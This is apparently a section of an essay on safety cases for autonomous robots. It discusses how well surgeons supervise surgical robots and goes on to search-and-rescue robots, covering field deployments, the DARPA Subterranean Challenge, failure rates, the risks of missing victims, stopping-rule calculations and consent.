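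Human control isn't automatically safer either. During the day of rabbit operations, the instruments sometimes strained against their entry points by more than the 5 mm limit. This happened only while a person was controlling the arms. Under the policy, the strain never exceeded 0.84 mm. The comparison is loose, since the person may have been doing different work, such as positioning the arms, but it suggests that an automatic limit should apply whoever is in control.

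Much of the disagreement is over whether the surgeon and the robot make the same mistakes. If the robot has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong duct and the surgeon has a 5% chance of missing the error, the chance of a wrong cut is 1 in 2,000. But the robot is most likely to choose wrongly when scarring or inflammation makes the main bile duct look like the cystic duct, and that appearance can fool a surgeon too. If the surgeon misses half of the robot's actual errors, the chance rises to 1 in 200.

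A team can measure $m$ instead of assuming it. In a simulator or on animal tissue, the team could program the robot to occasionally head for the wrong tube without warning, and record whether the surgeon stops it. If surgeons caught all of 60 such errors, the upper limit on $m$ would be about 5%. Another 150 clean procedures would put the upper limit on $c$ at about 2%. Together, these results would put the upper limit on the rate of wrong cuts at about 1 in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence. Testing the robot and surgeon as one unit would take about 2,300 procedures to establish the same limit with that confidence.

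The shortcut works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Any surgeon would notice a robot swerving towards an obviously wrong organ, so that test would not show whether surgeons catch subtler errors. The team should copy mistakes the robot has actually made, in the kinds of anatomy where it made them, and run the tests late in long sessions as well as at the start. If surgeons then missed many of the errors, the team could not count supervision as a safeguard for that step in the safety case, and would have to narrow the robot's domain or set a stricter limit on what it may cut.

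## Search and rescue robots: when not acting also costs lives

A surgeon who supervises a robot is usually beside the patient and can finish the operation by hand. The person in charge of a rescue robot may have only dim video of a place nobody can enter, and no video if the radio fails. In real disasters, people still steer the robots that go into damaged buildings, although these limits seem like a strong reason to let the robot decide for itself.

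### What rescue robots do today

Two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026 and killed more than 5,000 people. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* describes how a team from the university took snake-shaped robots to the coastal city of La Guaira and helped search several sites between 30 June and 3 July. One team member drove the robot remotely while rescue workers and civilians watched images from its front camera. *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) reports that the robot is on a tether and that its driver uses something like a video game controller. The team found no survivors. The robot was useful mainly for showing that some spaces were empty, so that crews could search elsewhere.

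Earlier deployments had similar results. *Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* (Whitman, Zevallos and colleagues, 2018) reports that a robot from the same laboratory saw into two spaces that ordinary search cameras could not reach, and confirmed that an open area was unoccupied. Robin Murphy, a roboticist who has taken robots to disasters since 2001, worked at the World Trade Center after the September 11 attacks. Murphy's *Trial by Fire* (2004) reports that small robots there went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, compared with 2 metres for a camera on a pole. The robots, all steered by people, found many sets of remains but no survivors.

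Rescuers in Kyiv use larger machines. *Robots save lives*, from GIZ, the German agency that bought the robots, lists their tasks as fighting fires, moving heavy loads, carrying injured people and taking samples. Operators can control the firefighting robots from cover, according to hmh.news. This matters especially in Ukraine because a second Russian strike may hit the rescuers. In UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots Helping Ukrainian Rescuers Save Lives After Russian Attacks*, Inna Kovtun, who leads the city's rescue robotics team, calls robots "an excellent tool in skilled hands" but does not think they will ever replace people.

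*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission in which a robot had to operate equipment as well as observe. Two weeks after a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, an explosive, shock-sensitive gas was found in a damaged reactor. Making it safe required opening a valve, which could itself have set off an explosion. The task force kept everyone about 200 metres away and sent in a tracked robot.

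The operators had rehearsed on a similar valve in another building, where the robot could reach the valve only by propping itself up in a way that risked tipping over. The plant's locksmith shop made an extension for the arm, with a loop of wire rope at the end that could pull the lever even if the arm was slightly out of position. During the mission, the robot reached the valve in about ten minutes and opened it. A drone outside the building filmed a flow meter, which showed that the protective gas was flowing in.

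The robot made no decisions itself, although the team had software that could have helped. The team had built a box of extra sensors and computers for this robot, but the box needed Wi-Fi, which nobody could set up over that distance in time, and it was not sealed against water and corrosive gas. The team removed the box and steered using the robot's three built-in cameras. The lack of a Wi-Fi link and a sealed case prevented autonomy here, and better artificial intelligence would not have solved either problem.

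### Why rescuers want more autonomy

Unreliable radio is the most obvious reason. At the chemical plant, the fire brigade gave up flying a drone indoors because the signal could not get through the building. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025) lists unreliable communications, rough ground, and hazards such as heat and radiation among the problems that still limit robots in the field. A tether avoids the radio problem but limits the robot's range and can tangle in rubble.

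Operators also get tired. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, describes a drone crew at the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii. The crew often wore gas masks, worked beside deafening explosions and were once on duty for more than 24 hours. On the third night they needed three attempts at a routine mapping flight. The drone had not recorded its pictures correctly, probably because someone had set it up wrong.

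A trapped person's chance of survival falls with every hour. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that in complex tasks a person can often steer only one robot at a time but can supervise four to eight that act partly on their own. Using such robots, a rescue service with two trained operators could search many more spaces in the first day.

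### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a three-year competition called the Subterranean Challenge to develop such robots. The final took place in September 2021 in a Kentucky cavern, on a course that combined tunnels, caves and urban spaces. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 items, including dummies that stood for survivors, backpacks, phones and gas leaks. Teams scored one point for each report that gave the right kind of item and a location within 5 metres of its true position. They could send only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. The robots did not have to be fully autonomous, but only one person per team could direct them or see their data, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021).

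Two teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, scored 23 points each, and CERBERUS won because it scored its last point slightly earlier. The other six teams scored 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2. Even the best teams scored nothing for more than four in ten of the items.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the winners' own account, reports that the organisers had added moving obstacles that could close off a passage behind a robot. Two of the team's four-legged robots met these obstacles and kept trying to retrace a blocked path. Only the supervisor could cancel the manoeuvre. He did so for one robot, which was within radio range, and sent it elsewhere. The other was out of range, and he did not realise that it was stuck but still working, so it stayed there for the rest of the run. It was operational for only 31% of its 57 minutes on the course. Retreating along a known path is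 a reasonable fallback, but this version depended on the radio to recover from a mistake in the places where the radio was least likely to work.

The team had set its gas detectors to respond at half the official concentration, hoping to detect leaks from farther away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and he scored no points between the 15th and the 33rd minute.

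One safeguard, a more cautious second planner, kept the robot from getting wedged in a gap between two cones. The software that chose where to explore repeatedly proposed going through the gap, which was too narrow for the robot, and the second planner rejected the route every time. This slowed the mission because the exploration software never received the rejections.

Fifth-placed CoSTAR could not deploy its robots normally because the machinery that moved them failed unexpectedly, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025). *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that third-placed MARBLE needed a person to intervene five times, and that seven of its 18 points came from the robots' first-person video. For these teams, autonomy meant that one person could manage several robots while often helping them.

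### What field trials have shown since

Robinson and colleagues measured how much a human operator contributes. They used CSIRO Data61's robots on three outdoor courses, each with 16 items to find in 30 minutes. Two expert operators ran each course twice, once directing the robots and once leaving them to explore alone. In both cases, a person checked the robots' finds before reporting them.

The robots found 90 of 96 items with an operator's direction and 81 without it. Most of the difference came from one pair of runs, in which an added obstacle left only a narrow way through. In that pair, the directed robots found 14 items and the undirected ones found 7. The two approaches did about equally well in the other pair of runs on the same course. An operator seems to add little to an ordinary search but to help a great deal when one occasionally goes badly, although six pairs of runs are too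 few to be confident.

Operators can also cause delay. In one directed run, a robot detected the dummy survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the report until almost 11 minutes into the mission. A real casualty might have been bleeding for the ten minutes in between. On average, operators took 1 minute 43 seconds to review a detection when they were also directing the robots and 1 minute 8 seconds when they were not.

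The robots detected the dummy in all twelve runs. That is encouraging, but the trial used only three dummies, one per course, with four runs each. It gives little information about how well the robots would detect people covered in dust or lying under furniture.

People are still in charge of the robots in recent competitions. *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a Chinese national contest for rescue robots in October 2026, with 29 teams in the final. Robots went first into smoke, mud and a container heated to about 140°C while people directed them from a safe distance.

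### How often robots fail, and why

In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, a thesis supervised by Murphy, Carlson (2004) pooled 13 studies of ground robots in rescue and urban military work. The robots went only 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common physical faults were in the control systems and the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings.

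These figures are more than twenty years old. Today's robots are surely better built, but they also go to harder places. In Robinson and colleagues' trial, the directed robots had one safety-related stop or fall per 9.4 hours of robot time, and the undirected robots had one per 6.2 hours. The paper reports a 34% reduction, but this compares two events with three, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

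If failures come at a steady average rate, with a mean of $M$ hours between them, the chance of at least one in a search lasting $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-t/M}.$$

For a two-hour search, the chance of a breakdown is about 28% if $M = 6$ and 10% if $M = 20$. A safety case for a rescue robot should therefore treat a breakdown as an ordinary event. It needs to show that the robot can break down anywhere on its route without trapping anyone, or that someone can pull it out.

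People cause many of the failures. Murphy reviewed 34 disasters and counted 13 failures that ended a robot's mission, according to an interview reposted as *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*. In Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies*, she attributes 51% of failures in disaster deployments to human error. She seems to hold designers responsible for some of these errors, which is fair because designers should expect operators to be tired in a disaster.

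In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres reviewed the logs of 34 drone missions flown after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022 and found 51 human errors. Only three missions had no errors, and four failed completely. None of the errors damaged a drone. Most were mundane, such as mislabelling files, which delayed data that commanders needed for their evening planning. In one failed mission, the crew forgot to switch on recording and did not notice that they had recorded nothing.

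Automation changed the kind of error more than the number:

| | Errors in following procedures | Errors in controlling or setting up the drone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous flight | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| Manual flight | 13 | 12 | 25 |

The crews flew 20 missions autonomously and 17 manually, counting three that used both. The tasks differed, so this is not a fair test of autonomy, but it suggests that many errors would remain even if the robot steered perfectly. The safety case has to cover every step by which information reaches the person who sends out the crews, because even a perfect search is useless if the result arrives after they have left.

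### Harms peculiar to rescue

A robot in a collapsed building can injure people it has never detected. In Robinson and colleagues' trial, one undirected robot pulled on temporary fencing and another got caught on equipment. Those mistakes were harmless in a field, but in a collapsed building the robot might pull on a prop holding up a ceiling. At the chemical plant, a dropped tool could have caused the explosion the mission was meant to prevent, so the team fastened the extension firmly to the gripper.

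A stuck robot can also block the only way in. The openings on DARPA's course were as small as 1 metre square, and a four-legged robot that broke down in one would block the next robot or a rescuer. The only robot rescuers failed to recover from the World Trade Center rubble was a wireless one that had lost its connection. Murphy told UST Media that only small robots, the size of a shoebox or shaped like a snake, were useful in that rubble. Small robots push less on the rubble and take up less of an opening, but they have room for fewer sensors, so they may miss more people.

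Missing people matters because most searches end with a report that nobody is there. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that a space contains a survivor, and that the robot would detect a survivor 80% of the time. After it finds no one, the chance that someone is there is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95} \approx 1\%.$$

If the robot can see only half the space and detects 50% of survivors, the chance that someone is still alive in a space where it found no one is about 2.6%. So of 100 such spaces that a commander rules out, between one and three would still hold a survivor. At the World Trade Center, operators missed several sets of remains in the robots' video.

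False alarms take rescuers away from people they could have saved. Murphy told UST Media that freeing a survivor takes 10 hours on average. A crew would usually discover a false alarm sooner, but it might first have to spend hours making the route safe.

A robot that finds a trapped person could kill them by immediately lifting the beam that pins them. When something heavy has pressed on a person for a long time, suddenly removing it can cause shock and kidney failure, known as crush syndrome, unless medics give the right drugs at the right time. This is a good reason to let a search robot look and listen but leave the lifting to a team with a medic.

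### When a missed victim costs more than a lost robot

Murphy argues that safely evacuating civilians is worth losing a drone over a lava field. The stopping rule, under which a robot should stop when the chance of error exceeds $S/H$, shows how far that reasoning applies.

Suppose a robot has to climb over a loose slab to search the space beyond. All the numbers here are invented. Losing the robot counts as 1 unit of harm and a death as 200. There is a 1 in 20 chance that someone is alive beyond the slab. That person has a 60% chance of survival if the robot finds them now, but 40% if they have to wait for a crew. Stopping therefore costs

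$$S = 0.05 \times (0.6 - 0.4) \times 200 = 2.$$

A team that thought only about its equipment might put the cost of stopping at 0.02, for a few wasted minutes, and tell the robot to stop at a 2% risk of losing it. Including the victim changes this completely. The harm of an error, $H$, also changes, because a robot that gets stuck has not found the victim either:

| What could go wrong | Harm if it does (H) | Harm of stopping (S) | Stop if the risk exceeds |
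|---|---|---|---|
| The robot gets stuck | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The slab falls and kills anyone beyond it | 1 + 6 = 7 | 2 | 29% |
| The slab may also kill a rescuer nearby (a 1 in 10 chance) | 7 + 20 = 27 | 2 | 7% |
| The only robot gets stuck, with 20 similar spaces left to search | 3 + 40 = 43 | 2 | 5% |

The first row supports Murphy's view, since the robot should attempt the climb even if it will probably get stuck. The last row shows that this view is wrong when nobody can replace the robot that day, even if it is cheap to buy, because later victims then go unfound. A team with five robots should therefore take much more risk with each one than a team that has only one.

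Now suppose the team hears tapping from beyond the slab and knows that someone is alive there. $S$ rises from 2 to 40. If the only danger is getting stuck, the threshold rises from 67% to 98%, so the team can accept much more risk to the robot. But if the slab could fall on the person, the threshold rises only from 29% to 33%, because knowing the person is there raises the expected harm from a fall as well as the expected benefit of the climb.

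The calculation assumes that a robot that gets across will find the person. If it missed half of survivors, the benefit of going on would halve and all the thresholds would fall. The team would also have to set these numbers on the day and change them when a rescuer moved next door or another robot arrived.

### Language models as the robot's judgement

A language or vision-language model could in principle weigh such things without anyone entering numbers. But in the harbour experiment by Christensen and colleagues, the best model made an acceptable choice in 68% of unusual scenes, which is a reason not to rely on one without supervision. A boat on open water also has more room for error than a robot under a slab. If the 32% rate of unacceptable choices carried over to rubble, which there is no particular reason to expect, it would be low enough for the first row of the table and too high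 for the other three.

Disasters also change how things look. Lichtenfeld and colleagues photographed pliers, a fire extinguisher and a door from the chemical plant, all burnt or badly corroded. They point out that such objects rarely appear in training data, so object detectors are likely to do worse on them. A useful test would show a model the same rooms before and after a fire, with and without a person, and count missed people separately from false alarms.

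For now, helping the supervisor looks like a safer job for these models. A model that merged the 30 gas reports into one entry would have saved the winning team's supervisor a lot of work. Its worst error would be to merge or hide a report of a survivor, and the designers could prevent this by always showing those reports separately.

### Who approves a deployment, and on what evidence

Rescue robots seem to have no equivalent of the FDA or California's DMV to examine their decisions before they enter a building, although drones have to follow aviation rules. The people running the response generally decide whether to deploy them. At the chemical plant, the task force met the company's crisis managers on the morning of the mission, settled the plan and chose to go ahead despite the risks. After Hurricane Ian, an incident commander asked for data and a task force leader assigned the drone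 flights.

The Venezuelan deployment began less formally. Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, found an online article about the snake robots and contacted the laboratory. Within 24 hours of her request the team was in Miami waiting for a flight, which was too little time for anyone to write a full safety case for the buildings in Venezuela. The team then worked with the Red Cross and other rescue teams there.

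Standard tests provide some of the evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed repeatable tests for response robots, such as climbing stairs, crossing uneven blocks, reading small details through a camera and working at the limit of radio range. The standards body ASTM publishes such tests through its committee on response robots, which is cited in *SPARC* (2026), a paper on a new rescue competition. The tests let a buyer compare two robots fairly. But if a robot crosses one obstacle 30 times without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate there is still about 10%. A robot could also pass every movement test and then report an occupied room as empty.

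Full safety cases are rare partly because operators still make so many of the judgements. The robots are also used rarely and in a different place each time, and many of them are research machines whose software changes constantly. Murphy has seen managers hesitate to use robots in emergencies, which is understandable when the only evidence is a demonstration and the developer's enthusiasm.

One practical approach is to write most of the safety case in advance and finish it at the site. The advance part would cover how often the robot breaks down, what it does without radio contact, how to recover it, and how likely it is to miss a person in various conditions. The part written on the day could fit on one page and would record who may be under or beside the route, an engineer's opinion of the structure, what would happen without the robot, and who has the authority to stop it. The German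 task force did much of this informally when it listed the dangers, rehearsed the task and chose a machine small enough to carry up the stairs.

### Using an unproven robot on people who cannot consent

Someone trapped under a building can't agree to a robot's risks. Rescuers already act without consent when they cut through a wall to reach an unconscious person, because almost anyone would want them to. The same reasoning justifies using an unproven robot if no human rescuer can reach the person in time. If rescuers wait until the robot has a complete safety case, the person will die of their injuries.

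The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because people who would want to be rescued may not want to be part of an experiment. Carnegie Mellon describes Venezuela as "a rare opportunity" for its researchers to evaluate their technology. It is fine to learn from a mission, but a team that wants to try out its robot is poorly placed to judge whether a search dog would do better. A robot can also endanger another person trapped lower down who gains nothing from the search.

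Medical research offers a partial model. American rules allow doctors to study an emergency treatment without the patient's consent only if the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient stands to benefit directly. The researchers must also consult the community beforehand. A city in an earthquake zone could consult its residents about rescue robots years before it needed them, and ask what risks they would accept.

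The strength of the objection depends on what the robot is allowed to do. It is weak against a light, tethered snake robot that only looks into spaces no one else can reach, provided that rescuers don't abandon a space based only on what it detects. It is much stronger against a robot that shifts rubble or decides without supervision which rooms are empty, because the victim would suffer if its untested judgement were wrong.

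Murphy recommends keeping new technology and software updates out of emergency deployments where possible. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a drone maker's compulsory update introduced a dangerous bug. The CERBERUS team similarly refused last-minute software changes before the final. A team could test new autonomy software without anyone's life depending on it by having the software record what it would do at each decision while a person drives the robot. After enough missions, the team could see how often the software would have turned back from a space where the operator went on to find someone.
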